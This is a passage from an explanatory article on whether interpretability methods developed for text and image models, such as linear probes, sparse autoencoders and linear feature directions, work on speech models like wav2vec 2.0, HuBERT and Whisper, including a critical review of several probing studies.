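# How Well Interpretability Methods Generalize Across Modalities: Speech Models as a Test

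## What makes speech a good test of interpretability methods?

Interpretability is the study of what a neural network represents and how it gets from its input to its output. Training on examples sets the millions or billions of numerical parameters that determine a network's behaviour, so the people who trained it cannot learn how it works by reading the code. Interpretability researchers therefore examine the network's activations, the vectors of numbers it computes at each layer and position for a given input, and try to work out what they represent.

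Most interpretability methods were developed on image classifiers and language models. *Interpreting OpenAI's Whisper* (2023), an early attempt to look inside a speech recognition system, noted how little work had been done on audio. Three years later, *AudioSAE* (Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues, 2026) still described the use of one popular method on audio models as largely unexplored. It is therefore unclear how much of what the field believes holds across modalities, the kinds of input a model handles. A finding may be modality-general, meaning that it recurs in speech, text and vision once other differences are accounted for, or it may be a domain artifact that depends on the data, models or evaluation tools used where the method was developed. Speech models can help distinguish the two, but only imperfectly, because a change of modality usually also brings a change of architecture and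 training objective.

### From a sound wave to activations

Suppose someone says "bad tip" in 0.6 seconds. A microphone records air pressure, and speech models commonly use 16,000 measurements per second, so the recording, called a waveform, is a list of 9,600 numbers. A single number in the list carries almost no information by itself.

One standard step is to turn the waveform into a spectrogram, a picture of how much energy the sound has at each frequency over time. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2022) describes the version used for Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model. A 25-millisecond window slides along the waveform in steps of 10 milliseconds, and at each step the program measures the energy in 80 frequency bands. "Bad tip" becomes about 60 columns of 80 numbers. The vowels show up as horizontal bands of energy and the [t] as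 a gap followed by a burst of noise. Two small convolution layers (filters that slide along the time axis) then halve the number of steps, leaving one vector per 20 milliseconds.

Such a time step is called a frame. HuBERT, WavLM and wav2vec 2.0 produce frames without a spectrogram. Their seven convolution layers turn the raw waveform into one vector per 320 samples, which is also 20 milliseconds. Either way, "bad tip" becomes about 30 frames, whereas a text language model would receive it as about two tokens (words or pieces of words).

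The frames then pass through a stack of transformer layers. Each layer updates every frame's vector with information from the other frames, so the vector at frame 12 soon depends on much more than its own 20 milliseconds of sound. The smaller version of wav2vec 2.0 has 12 of these layers and 768 numbers per frame. For two short words, that makes about 23,000 numbers per layer and over a quarter of a million across all 12.

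Phonetics, the science of speech sounds, provides a list of properties one would hope to find in a speech model's representations. "Bad tip" contains six phones, or single speech sounds as produced: [b], a vowel, [d], [t], another vowel and [p]. Phones break down further into phonological features, the properties that distinguish one sound from another. A speaker makes [b] and [p] by closing both lips (they are bilabial) and [d] and [t] by putting the tongue tip to the ridge behind the upper teeth (they are alveolar). The vocal folds vibrate in [b] and [d], which is called voicing, but not in [p] and [t]. The four consonants form a square, with voicing along one side and place of articulation along the other. Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *[b] = [d]*, take their features from PanPhon, a database that marks each phone as plus, minus or not applicable on 21 such properties. They average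 a model's frames from the start of a phone to its end to get one vector per phone.

### What the models learn from

The three self-supervised speech models that come up most often all learn from unlabelled audio by predicting hidden parts of it. In *wav2vec 2.0*, Baevski, Zhou and colleagues (2020) hide about 49% of the frames, in stretches that average 299 milliseconds, half the time it takes to say "bad tip". For each hidden frame, the model has to pick the true sound unit from a set that also includes 100 distractors, and it learns the inventory of units during the same training. The distractors come from other hidden frames of the same utterance, so knowing the speaker or the room helps little.

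*HuBERT* (Hsu, Bolte and colleagues, 2021) trains a model to predict labels rather than pick the right answer from several candidates. It first sorts frames into 100 clusters using simple acoustic measurements, then trains the model to predict the cluster number of each masked frame. Next, it clusters the trained model's middle-layer activations into 500 groups and trains again on these better labels. The clusters need not match real phones, because it matters more that similar sounds consistently get the same label.

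Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021) train WavLM on HuBERT's task but with harder audio. They mix noise or a second voice into some recordings and still have the model predict the labels of the original speech, so it has to identify the main voice. They also expand the training data to 94,000 hours by adding podcasts, online video and European Parliament recordings to the audiobooks used to train HuBERT.

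Whisper, by contrast, learns from transcripts. Radford and colleagues collected 680,000 hours of transcribed audio from the internet. An encoder turns each 30-second segment into 1,500 frames, and a decoder uses those frames to generate the transcript token by token. The model also learns to translate speech into English, identify the language and detect when nobody is speaking. Apart from these tasks, training does not directly reward the encoder for keeping information that a transcript leaves out, such as the speaker's mood.

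Speech language models come closest to ordinary text models. *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models* (Arora, Chang and colleagues, 2025) sorts them into three families. Pure speech models split a recording into discrete tokens and learn to predict the next one. Speech+text models do this for speech and text jointly. Speech-aware text models add a speech encoder to an existing text model and output text. Phonetic tokens, usually clusters of a self-supervised model's activations, lose much of the speaker's voice, while audio codec tokens, which come from audio compression, keep it. *Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders* (Koriagin, Aparin and colleagues, 2026) describes one example, the text-to-speech system CosyVoice3, whose core is a small text language model. It reads a text prefix and then generates 25 speech tokens per second, so "bad tip"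 takes 15 tokens. Text and speech pass through the same layers and weights.

### Neurons, features and directions

The simplest thing to examine in a network is a neuron, one entry in an activation vector. Researchers found in image models and then in language models that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated features, or properties of the input that the network represents. This makes them harder to interpret than if each neuron stood for one feature.

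*Interpreting OpenAI's Whisper* reports the same for sound. If you listen only to the clips that excite a neuron most, it can seem to respond to a single sound, but clips that excite it less contain other sounds too. One neuron in the smallest Whisper model responds to "sh", "ch" and "j", and another to "c" and "g". A phonetician would say the sounds in each group are related, since "sh", "ch" and "j" are all hissing sounds made just behind the alveolar ridge, and hard "c" and hard "g" differ only in voicing. So each neuron could well be tracking a single phonological property. In a text model, a neuron might respond to legal phrases and to Korean words, and there is no comparable science for judging whether those are related.

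A popular explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has dimensions. A 768-dimensional space has room for only 768 mutually perpendicular directions, but for far more that are nearly perpendicular. If few features are present at once, the network can represent each feature with its own direction and only slight interference. Each neuron then helps represent many features. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat superposition as a hypothesis in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, because polysemantic neurons can also arise in networks with more than enough neurons for their features.

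Behind superposition stands the idea that features are directions in the first place. In symbols, the activation $h(x)$ for an input $x$ is roughly a weighted sum,

$$h(x) \approx \sum_i \alpha_i(x)\,\phi_i,$$

where $\phi_i$ is the direction for feature $i$ and $\alpha_i(x)$ is how strongly that feature is present. The strong version holds that all features work this way. The weak version, that some do, has much better support, and Barez and colleagues list a number of counterexamples to the strong one. The best-known illustration comes from text, where early word vectors placed "king" minus "man" plus "woman" close to "queen". Choi and colleagues ask the matching question about sound: whether [d] minus [t], which ought to leave voicing, turns [p] into something close to [b].

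### Three methods and where they matured

Probing means training a simple classifier on a model's frozen activations to predict a property of the input, such as whether the current frame is voiced. The method matured in language processing, where researchers between 2016 and 2019 catalogued many grammatical properties that probes could predict from the activations of text models. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it.

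Feature visualization, which comes from vision research, finds or synthesises the inputs that most strongly activate a chosen neuron or direction. Zeiler and Fergus used early forms of it in 2014 to show that the first layers of an image classifier detect edges and later layers detect more complex patterns. A series of articles in the online journal *Distill* developed it further from 2017. The method has always relied on a person to look at the resulting picture and recognise something in it.

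A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, in the hope that each direction stands for one feature. Researchers refined SAEs on language models, and by mid-2024 they were running them on models with billions of parameters. Neuroscientists had already used the underlying mathematics, sparse coding, to decompose natural images in the 1990s, before it was applied to text.

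### How speech differs from text and images

Speech is a good test case largely because its signals are what Hsu and colleagues call "continuous-valued sequences". Text is also a sequence, but its items come from a finite vocabulary. Images are also continuous, but *Self-Supervised Speech Representation Learning* (Mohamed, Lee and colleagues, 2022) points out that they usually have a fixed size, while an utterance can be any length. If a finding holds for text and speech but not for images, it may depend on the input being a sequence. If it holds for speech and images but not for text, the discrete vocabulary of text may be the reason.

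Speech also lacks clear boundaries between words and sounds. Written English puts a space between "bad" and "tip", but a speaker will often make a single closure of the tongue for the [d] and the [t], so no exact point in the waveform marks the end of "bad". Silence doesn't reliably mark boundaries either, since the gap inside a [t] can be as quiet as a pause. Somebody therefore has to decide which frames count as the [d] before training a probe. Choi and colleagues rely on recordings that people segmented by hand.

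The boundaries people mark between phones are also partly a convenience. "Bad tip" has about five frames per phone, but the evidence for a consonant extends beyond its own frames. In "apply", as Choi and colleagues note, cues to the [p] include a shift at the end of the preceding vowel and a partial loss of voicing in the following [l]. A direction that becomes active during a vowel may therefore be responding to the next consonant. Neighbouring frames also resemble each other closely, so a thousand frames provide much less evidence than a thousand independent examples.

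Speech also carries information that a transcript leaves out, and saying the same sentence twice never produces the same waveform. Mohamed and colleagues list speaker identity, style, emotion, background noise and recording channel noise as part of this extra information. Different tasks need different parts of the signal. Chen and colleagues observe that speaker verification requires ignoring what was said, while speech recognition requires ignoring who said it. Because the signal mixes all of this together, there are more possible explanations for what any one neuron responds to. Most of the neurons catalogued in *Interpreting OpenAI's Whisper* respond to phones, but two respond to noise and one responds to a microphone turning on.

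### The yardstick that phonetics supplies

Despite these difficulties, speech has one large advantage. Phoneticians worked out which properties distinguish speech sounds long before neural networks existed, and instruments can measure many of those properties. For example, the lowest resonance of the vocal tract, called the first formant, falls in frequency as the tongue rises. If a direction in a model represents tongue height, then moving along it toward a higher tongue position and turning the result back into sound should lower the first formant. A program can check this without anyone having to describe in words what the direction means.

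Choi and colleagues pair eight phonological features with measurements of this kind. For example, they pair vowel height with the first formant, backness and lip rounding with the second, and nasality with the width of the first formant's peak. Some features share a measurement. They measure both voicing and stridency (the hiss of an [s]) by where the energy in the spectrum is centred, and expect stridency to raise the centre and voicing to lower it, so a higher centre could mean more stridency or less voicing.

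This yardstick covers speech sounds well, but emotion and recording conditions much less well. It is also less complete outside the best-studied languages. In a collection of recordings from 95 languages, Choi and colleagues kept only 57 of 567 phones, mainly because they required at least 50 examples of each. A network also may not divide sound into the same features as PanPhon. If a method finds voicing and nasality, that is good evidence that it works, but a direction that matches nothing in the database could be either a failure of the method or a real feature without a name.

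### Four senses in which a method can carry over

A method "works on speech" can mean that the procedure runs, that its quality scores keep their meaning, that the same findings appear in speech models, or that its causal conclusions also hold there. A method can pass one of these tests and fail another, so the following sections apply all four to probing, feature visualization and SAEs.

The least demanding test of a method is whether its procedure runs on a speech model, and methods usually pass. A probe or an SAE takes in vectors, and the arithmetic is the same whether they came from a word or from 20 milliseconds of sound. Aparin and colleagues found an exception. They trained SAEs on HuBERT and Whisper without trouble, then tried EnCodec, an audio compression network, and left it out of their paper because the result was not sparse enough.

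Speech also tests whether a method's scores keep their meaning across modalities, which is easier to overlook. Aparin and colleagues allow about 50 active features per frame, which is within the usual range for text. But on "bad tip" that comes to some 1,500 activations, against 100 for a text model that reads two tokens, so the same setting gives very different levels of sparsity. In the CosyVoice3 study, Koriagin and colleagues have a language model write a short label for each SAE feature, then test how well the label separates examples that activate the feature from examples that do not. A perfect score is 1 and guessing gives 0.5. Features tied to text average 0.921 and features tied to speech average 0.653. The speech features may be less coherent, but the gap could also come from the labelling model. It sees the exact token marked when the evidence is text, but gets a one-second clip,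 25 speech tokens long, when the evidence is sound. It may also be worse at listening than at reading. Although both averages are computed with the same formula, we cannot tell from them which explanation is right.

Findings recur if speech models contain the same sort of thing that the method found elsewhere, such as polysemantic neurons or features that lie along directions. Barez and colleagues distinguish a weak form of the claim that findings recur, in which different networks arrive at the same computational patterns, from a strong form, in which their internal representations converge. The strong form looks doubtful even within speech, since Aparin and colleagues found that the SAE features of HuBERT do not align with those of Whisper.

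Showing that a model uses a feature requires an intervention. Suppose a probe finds a direction in Whisper's encoder activations that predicts voicing almost perfectly. The decoder might still not use that direction, and might distinguish "bad" from "pad" by another cue, such as the length of the puff of air after the lips open. Testing this requires changing the activations along the voicing direction only and checking whether the transcript changes from "bad" to "pad".

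## What do probes find in speech models, and how far can they be trusted?

The simplest way to look for a property such as voicing in a speech model is to train a linear probe. Suppose an activation $h$ contains $d$ numbers and the property has $k$ possible values. The probe computes

$$\mathcal{P}(h) = Wh + b,$$

where $W$ is a $k \times d$ table of weights and $b$ is a list of $k$ constants. This gives one score per value, and the highest score is the probe's answer. To probe HuBERT for voicing, a researcher would collect frames from sounds such as [b], [d], [p] and [t], label each frame as voiced or voiceless, and adjust $W$ and $b$ until the scores match the labels as well as possible. With 768 numbers per frame and two values, that means fitting 1,538 parameters. The accuracy that counts is the one on frames that played no part in the fitting.

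Researchers keep probes simple because a powerful enough classifier could find voicing in the raw waveform, which contains at least as much information about the recording as any layer of the network. A linear probe tests whether the network has rearranged that information so that a weighted sum is enough to recover it.

### From frames to labels

A text model has one vector per token, so it is clear which vector a label such as "noun" belongs to. In speech, the boundaries between sounds must first be located. Most of the layer-by-layer studies estimate them with the Montreal Forced Aligner, a program that matches a recording to its transcript. *Lost but not erased* (2026) then labels each frame with the phoneme that fills most of it (a phoneme is a group of phones that a language treats as the same sound). The labels are therefore estimates too, and some of a probe's apparent mistakes near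 boundaries will be the aligner's.

Researchers can also average a longer stretch of frames into one vector. Pasad, Chou and Livescu (*Layer-wise Analysis of a Self-supervised Speech Representation Model*, 2021) average every frame of a word, but only the central third of each phone, because the edges carry traces of the neighbouring sounds. In "bad tip", that leaves one or two frames per phone. Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (*Beyond Transcription*, 2025) average a whole recording, which makes sense for the speaker's gender but would blur a property that lasts a tenth of a second.

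The pooling method can change how speech models compare. Pasad, Chien and colleagues (2023), in *What Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Know About Words?*, tested how well activations reveal whether two recordings contain the same word. When they averaged each word's frames and compared the averages, the models differed widely, and wav2vec 2.0 trailed HuBERT and WavLM. When they instead trained a small recurrent network to read the frames in order, the gap nearly closed. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the base models scored 0.93 (wav2vec 2.0), 0.94 (HuBERT) and 0.95 (WavLM). Averaging had hidden information in wav2vec 2.0's activations that distinguishes words.

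### Comparing layers without training a classifier

Pasad and colleagues wanted to avoid the many decisions that go into training a classifier, so most of their layer-by-layer comparisons use canonical correlation analysis (CCA). CCA works on pairs of vectors, $x$ and $y$. Here $x$ might be a layer's activation for one phone, and $y$ the phone's label written as 39 numbers, of which one is 1 and the rest are 0. The method looks for a weighted sum of the numbers in $x$ and a weighted sum of the numbers in $y$ that rise and fall together as closely as possible:

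$$(v_1, w_1) = \arg\max_{v,\,w}\ \operatorname{corr}(v^\top x,\ w^\top y).$$

It then searches for more pairs of directions, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The score is the average of all these correlations and can be at most 1. Pasad and colleagues use a version that gives more weight to directions that account for more of the activation. Unlike a classifier's labels, $y$ can also be continuous, such as the 80 energies in a column of a spectrogram or a word vector learned from text.

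CCA has an exact solution that is quick to compute. *Comparative layer-wise analysis of self-supervised speech models* (Pasad, Shi and Livescu, 2022) needed only about 7,000 phones at a time to compare 11 models. But CCA resembles linear probing. With labels for $y$, it finds the same directions as linear discriminant analysis, a classical linear classifier. Like a linear probe, it also misses nonlinear relationships, as *A Quantitative Approach to Understand Self-Supervised Models as Cross-lingual Feature Extractors* (2023) points out. CCA can also overfit. The 2021 study computed its scores on the same data it had used to find the directions, but the 2022 study used held-out data for scoring and found similar trends, so overfitting probably didn't produce them.

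### Does depth run from simple to abstract?

In the 2021 results for the 12-layer version of wav2vec 2.0, the earliest transformer layers correlate strongly with the spectrogram, information about phones peaks around layers 6 and 7, and the correlation with word vectors learned from text peaks at layers 7 and 8. After this apparent progression from sound to meaning, the trend reverses, and the activations become more like the network's input again.

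This happens because the training task is to pick the true sound unit for a hidden frame, and for that the final layers need something that resembles the output of the convolution layers at the start. Pasad and colleagues found that the reversal disappeared in versions of wav2vec 2.0 trained further to transcribe speech. They also predicted that if the last layers specialise in recovering the input, they should be a poor starting point for transcription, and resetting them to random values before the further training should help. Resetting them cut the word error rate from 49.0% to 44.1% with ten minutes of transcribed speech, but made little difference on clean recordings with ten hours.

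HuBERT's base version has the same arrangement of convolution and transformer layers as wav2vec 2.0 and learned from the same 960 hours of audiobooks, yet Pasad and colleagues found its phone and word information concentrated in later layers. This information is also concentrated in later layers in WavLM. Both HuBERT and WavLM learn to predict cluster labels derived from HuBERT's intermediate layers. These labels are further removed from raw sound than the targets of wav2vec 2.0.

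HuBERT is trained in two rounds that use the same form of task and differ only in their labels. The first round's labels come from simple acoustic measurements, and phone information peaks at a lower layer after that round than after the second. This comparison is among the closest in the layer-wise literature to a controlled experiment. The 2022 study therefore suggests that what a model has to predict may matter more for the layer order than the mathematical form of the loss.

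*What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?* (Pasad, 2025) also examines Whisper, whose encoder never has to recover its input. Whisper's activations keep moving further from the input with depth. *Layer-wise Probing of wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper for Consonant Cluster Reduction* (2026) reviews earlier probing work that found Whisper's middle layers particularly informative about unusual pronunciations. In a network with random weights, the activations change little from layer to layer, so the architecture alone doesn't produce these patterns.

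The usual comparison from text is BERT, a model that learns to fill in masked words. Tenney, Das and Pavlick reported in 2019 that BERT encodes parts of speech, grammatical relations and entities best at different layers, in roughly the order a traditional language-processing pipeline would compute them. Niu, Lu and Penn re-examined the evidence for such a neat separation in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* (2022) and found it inconclusive.

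The separation is even weaker in speech models. Pasad and colleagues found that information about a word's sound peaks at lower layers than information about its grammar and meaning, but the same intermediate layers correlate best with both grammar and meaning in the 12-layer models. They suspect that speech models use most of their layers to work out the sounds, whereas BERT receives pieces of words as input.

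Another finding about BERT carries over better to speech models. As Pasad and colleagues note, BERT's activations also move away from the input and then back towards it, and BERT also learns by predicting masked parts of its input. Training seems to affect what each layer represents in image networks too. In the classifiers that Zeiler and Fergus examined, features become more complex with depth, an order favoured by training the last layer to name an object. When OpenAI researchers trained a transformer to predict images pixel by pixel in *Generative Pretraining from Pixels* (2020), the middle layers were best for recognising objects.

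The start of the simple-to-abstract sequence seems to hold across modalities, since the first layers of a trained network stay close to the input in all three domains. What later layers represent depends heavily on what the last layer has to produce, so the full progression from simple to abstract describes networks whose training target is itself abstract.

Even a clear peak needs careful interpretation, because these scores measure only what is available within the frames of a given phone or word, and attention can move information to other frames. If the score for [d] falls in the last layers of wav2vec 2.0, the network may have discarded some information about the [d] or spread it over the surrounding frames.

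### Control tasks and untrained networks

A probe can also succeed for reasons that have little to do with what the network learned. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), by Hewitt and Liang, introduced a way to check for this in text models. A control task replaces the real labels with random ones that stay the same for each word. Every "bad" might become a verb and every "tip" a preposition. The only way to get these right should be to memorise them, so the difference

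$$\text{selectivity} = \text{Acc}_{\text{linguistic}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{control}}$$

should show how much of a probe's accuracy reflects the representation. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy, which is one reason why linear probes are popular.

Barez and colleagues treat high selectivity as a sign that a representation encodes a property. This calls for caution, because *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on the control task was substantially lower for a text model with random weights than for a trained one. The control score therefore depends on the representation as well as on the probe. A model that separates words cleanly makes both real and random labels easier to learn, and the higher accuracy on random labels lowers its selectivity.

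This problem would be severe with phones. Suppose we give each of 39 phones a random label, A or B. In a space with 768 dimensions, a flat boundary can almost always divide 39 points into any two groups. If the model separates phones well, a probe could therefore learn the random labels nearly as easily as voicing, and selectivity would be close to zero even if the model represented voicing perfectly. A better control is to test the probe on phones it has never seen, for example by training on [b], [p], [d] and [t] and testing on [g] and [k]. The [b] = [d] study examines a similar question, whether the same voicing direction works for different consonants.

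Untrained networks make a more useful baseline for speech. *Human-like Linguistic Biases in Neural Speech Models* (2024) trained probes to tell [l] from [r]. Their accuracy was 90 to 99% on trained audio models and 62 to 71% on untrained ones, while guessing would give 50%. Random filters preserve much of the sound, and a probe can use it. *Analyzing analytical methods* (2020) found a speech network in which phonemes were only slightly easier to decode after training than before. Without the untrained version for comparison, the trained network's score would have looked like evidence of learning.

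*Probing self-supervised speech models for phonetic and phonemic information* (Martin, Gauthier and colleagues, 2023) reports the most careful test of this kind, using the words "peak", "speak" and "beak". The [p] in "peak" comes with a puff of air. The [p] in "speak" does not, so it sounds much like the start of "beak", but in the sound system of English it belongs with the [p] in "peak". A probe that groups "speak" with "peak" therefore seems to show that the model represents something more abstract than acoustics.

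But the probe could succeed just by detecting whether an [s] comes before the sound. Martin and colleagues rule this out by adding a third group of sounds that also follow an [s] and requiring the probe to tell all three groups apart. They run the same probes on HuBERT, a HuBERT trained on non-speech audio, a HuBERT with random weights and a plain spectrogram.

When the probe uses all 768 dimensions, both trained networks score almost perfectly in their transformer layers, while the random network does worse but still beats chance. Near-perfect scores can hide differences between networks, so Martin and colleagues repeat the test with only the 8 or 16 strongest dimensions of each network's activations. The HuBERT trained on speech now does best, which shows that its training on speech did add something.

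The experiment still has weaknesses. All the recordings come from one speaker. The random and non-speech networks also did better on the abstract grouping than on the acoustic one. Martin and colleagues did not expect this result, which suggests that some other cue remained.

Probe results also depend on how researchers split the data into training and test sets. Neighbouring frames are so alike that a probe trained on frame 12 of a recording and tested on frame 13 can succeed by recognising the recording. Holding out whole recordings prevents this. Researchers also need to hold out speakers to show that a probe has learned voicing rather than a few familiar voices, and to hold out words to show that it has learned a category of words.

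### Four properties in Whisper's encoder

Glazer and colleagues trained linear probes on each of the 32 encoder layers of Whisper-large-v3 and reported the best layer for each property.

| Property | Best layer | Accuracy | Guessing | Material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker gender | 25 | 94.6% | about 50% | 2,000 training clips, 500 test clips |
| Clean or noisy speech | 27 | 90.0% | about 50% | two parts of the LibriSpeech audiobook collection; number of clips not stated |
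| Accent (four groups) | 22 | 97.0% | 25% | 2,400 training clips, 337 test clips |
| Semantic category, two at a time | last | 85.6% on average | 50% | 50 synthetic spoken words per category |

Whisper is not trained to predict the speaker's gender or accent, so it is interesting that probes can recover them so easily. However, the study does not compare these results with those from an untrained Whisper or a raw spectrogram, and each of the four numbers needs some qualification.

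The gender result is the most reliable. LibriSpeech keeps its test speakers separate from its training speakers, so the probe had to generalise to new voices. However, the 500 test clips come from only 40 people, so the effective sample is much smaller than 500. Accuracy at the start of the encoder is 55.5%, so the later layers make gender easier to decode. A baseline that used only the speaker's pitch would show how much of the 94.6% accuracy requires a network like Whisper.

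Glazer and colleagues also asked Qwen2-Audio, a language model that receives the output of the same encoder, and its written answers were right 87.8% of the time. They conclude that the model encodes more information than its outputs show. That may be true, but the probe was trained on 2,000 labelled examples, while Qwen2-Audio was only asked the question.

The noise probe detects how hard a recording is to transcribe, which may not reflect noise. It learns to separate LibriSpeech's "clean" recordings from its "other" recordings, a split based on how many errors a speech recogniser made on each speaker. Background noise causes such errors, but so do unfamiliar accents and unclear articulation. Adding measured amounts of noise to the same recordings would test whether the probe responds to noise.

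The accent figure is the least reliable. The 97.0% comes from layer 22, which is missing from the layer-by-layer results in the study's appendix. Those results show 79.0% at layer 20, 82.5% at layer 25, and nothing higher. Accuracy changes gradually across all the other layers, so a jump of 18 points within two layers, followed by a fall of almost 15, would be very strange. The appendix percentages are also all consistent with 50 test clips per accent, or 200 in total, instead of 337, so the two sets of results probably come from different test data. Glazer and colleagues also do not mention keeping speakers apart. If some speakers appear in both training and test clips, the probe could score well by recognising individuals. About 80% is the safer figure, which is still far above chance.

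These results also complicate the idea that features become more abstract in later layers. Gender is a fairly basic property of a voice, yet it peaks at layer 25, after the first signs of semantic categories at layers 18 to 21. Averaging over the whole clip may contribute to this, because many frames in the later layers could contain a summary of the speaker, which would then be easy to detect in the average.

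### Word meaning or word sound?

Speech researchers often use "semantic" loosely, for instance when they call the phonetic tokens from HuBERT or WavLM "semantic tokens". *Speech Codec Probing from Semantic and Phonetic Perspectives* (2026) distinguishes the two more usefully. A semantic representation places "big" near "large", and a phonetic one places "accept" near "except". Researchers disagree about how much semantic information, in this sense, speech encoders contain.

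The semantic result from Glazer and colleagues is one of the boldest claims in favour. They synthesised 50 words from each of several categories, such as fruits, clothing and countries, and trained a separate probe for each pair of categories. They used the same voice settings throughout, so the probe can't use the speaker as a cue. They also tested it on held-out words, so it can't succeed by memorising that "apple" is a fruit and must rely on something that fruit words share.

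What they share could be meaning or sound. Many country names end in "-ia" or "-land", many professions in "-er" or "-ist", and many academic subjects in "-ology" or "-ics". Names of body parts tend to be short. The scores in the appendix fit the sound explanation fairly well. Pairs that include countries average 91.2% and professions come next at 84.2%, while clothing, whose names have no typical ending, averages 72.6%. Academic subjects are an exception at 73.0%. The study has no sound-based baseline, such as a probe given only each word's phones or length.

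Glazer and colleagues found that accuracy rises with depth and peaks in the last layer. Crude acoustic cues should already be available in the first few layers, so this pattern suggests that the probe isn't relying on the crudest ones. It could still be relying on word endings, because a deep layer could represent "ends in -ia" much more clearly than a spectrogram does.

The numbers behind the average are also unclear. The text gives 66 pairs of categories and the appendix 47. The appendix lists 11 categories, which would make 55 pairs; 66 pairs would require 12. For countries against clothing, the text gives 96.7% and the appendix 100%. Percentages such as 93.3 and 96.7 suggest about 30 test words per pair, so one word would shift a result by more than three points. The AAAI-26 conference version keeps the 85.6% but omits the number of pairs. Glazer and colleagues also have evidence from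 patching experiments that the encoder uses context, but context could influence a transcript without the encoder representing what words mean.

In *Self-Supervised Speech Representations are More Phonetic than Semantic*, Choi, Pasad and colleagues (2024) compared how self-supervised models represent pairs of words that sound alike, such as "dog" and "dig", and pairs with similar meanings, such as "dog" and "puppy". For each pair, they measured the cosine similarity of the two activations, which is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction. They subtracted the average similarity of random word pairs, because all activations in these models point in roughly similar directions. In every layer of every model they tested, including versions of wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM, words that sound alike had more similar activations than synonyms did, though synonyms were still somewhat more similar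 than random pairs.

Choi and colleagues also show that high accuracy on Fluent Speech Commands, a standard benchmark, is not evidence that a model represents meaning. The task is to work out what a speaker wants a device to do, and frozen speech models reach over 99%. But Choi and colleagues trained a simple decision tree on only the counts of each word in an utterance, which carry no information about word order or what the words mean, and it scored 100%.

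However, the comparison between similar sounds and similar meanings is somewhat uneven. Choi and colleagues count words as sounding alike only if they are as close as the closest 0.1% of random pairs. Their synonyms come from WordNet, a dictionary database, and include any words that share a sense, so "study" and "take" qualify because both can mean taking a course. With stricter synonyms, the gap might well be smaller. For most of the analysis, they also feed the model each word on its own, without the context that would help identify its meaning.

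*Do speech foundation models really learn words?* (Huo and Dunbar, 2026) raises a deeper objection, which is that cosine similarity combines all dimensions. If a model represents sound in several hundred dimensions and meaning precisely in twenty, sound will dominate the cosine even though a probe could easily read the meaning. So the results of Choi and colleagues don't contradict those of Glazer and colleagues, because the space as a whole can follow sound while a few directions follow meaning. The models also differ, and Whisper is more likely to represent meaning than HuBERT because it was trained on transcripts and translations.

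Huo and Dunbar instead try to remove phoneme information from the activations and see what remains. Their method amounts to subtracting each phoneme's average activation in a layer of HuBERT or wav2vec 2.0 from every frame with that phoneme. In layer 9 of HuBERT, a probe's accuracy at naming the phoneme falls from 86% to 28%, compared with 11.6% for always guessing the most common one. A probe that identifies the word from more than 8,000 options is still right somewhat over 90% of the time in the best layers. They then subtract the average for each sequence of three phonemes. This considerably lowers word accuracy for words of three to six phonemes, but accuracy stays well above what could be achieved by guessing from the sequence alone.

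Huo and Dunbar conclude that the later layers treat words as units to some extent, but add that this does not show whether the models encode what words mean. A frame could also carry information about a longer string of sounds. *Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context via Position-dependent Orthogonal Subspaces* (2026) argues, as its title indicates, that these models keep neighbouring phones in separate sets of directions. If a frame in the middle of "banana" represents enough of its neighbours, a probe can identify the word by sound alone. Huo and Dunbar also use five-fold cross-validation on frames without saying whether frames from one recording can end up in both the training and the test set. If they can, the 90% is too high.

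Other evidence suggests that self-supervised models do represent some meaning. In 2021, Pasad and colleagues measured how closely the similarity of activations for pairs of words matched human judgements of their similarity in meaning. The large version of wav2vec 2.0 did worse than models trained specifically to learn word meanings, including one that learns them from speech, but better than two baselines that use no information about meaning, one based on spelling and the other on pronunciation. The Whisper result lacks a pronunciation baseline.

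In 2023, Pasad and colleagues ran a similar test on 638 pairs of spoken sentences. The share of words that two sentences have in common correlates at 0.4 with human ratings of their similarity, and the best layers of the speech models have correlations at least 50% higher. The highest, 0.64, came from a model that had also learned from images, while a text model reaches 0.77. Counting shared words is a rather weak baseline, though, because it treats "arrest" and "arrested" as completely different words even though they sound almost the same.

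The amount of meaning a model captures may also depend on its training task, as the layer order does. *Representing Speech Through Autoregressive Prediction of Cochlear Tokens* (2025) introduces AuriStream, which learns to predict the next piece of sound instead of a masked one, much as text models predict the next token. AuriStream identified words less well than HuBERT and WavLM, but its similarity scores for word pairs such as "water" and "river" matched human judgements better than those of the other models compared. If models learned word meaning only as a by-product of recognising words, we would expect the models that identify words better to also match human judgements better.

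The evidence best supports the view that self-supervised speech models represent some word meaning, but much less prominently than sound. A stronger claim about Whisper is plausible but still lacks its most important control, which would be easy to run. Glazer and colleagues' probes could be retrained once using only each word's phones and length, and again on categories whose words have matching endings and lengths. If the encoder kept its advantage in both tests, sound would no longer be a good explanation for it.

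## Are features linear directions in speech models too?

The linear representation hypothesis holds that the network represents a property such as voicing as a direction, which is more than a successful linear probe shows. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) describes it as "not one hypothesis but a family", and researchers often cite evidence for one member as evidence for another.

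Take two inputs $x$ and $x'$ that differ only in that $x'$ is voiced, with activations $h(x)$ and $h(x')$. The weakest claim is that a linear map can read off the property, which is what a probe tests. A stronger claim is that differences compose by addition, so that the same vector $v$ turns any voiceless sound into its voiced partner:

$$h(x') - h(x) = v.$$

Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Do vision models know that three is three?*, distinguish this from a looser version, $h(x') - h(x) = \alpha v$, in which the difference always points the same way but can vary in length. Finally, one can claim that distance along the direction corresponds to the degree of the feature, so $h(x) + \lambda v$ represents a slightly voiced sound when $\lambda$ is small and a strongly voiced one when $\lambda$ is large.

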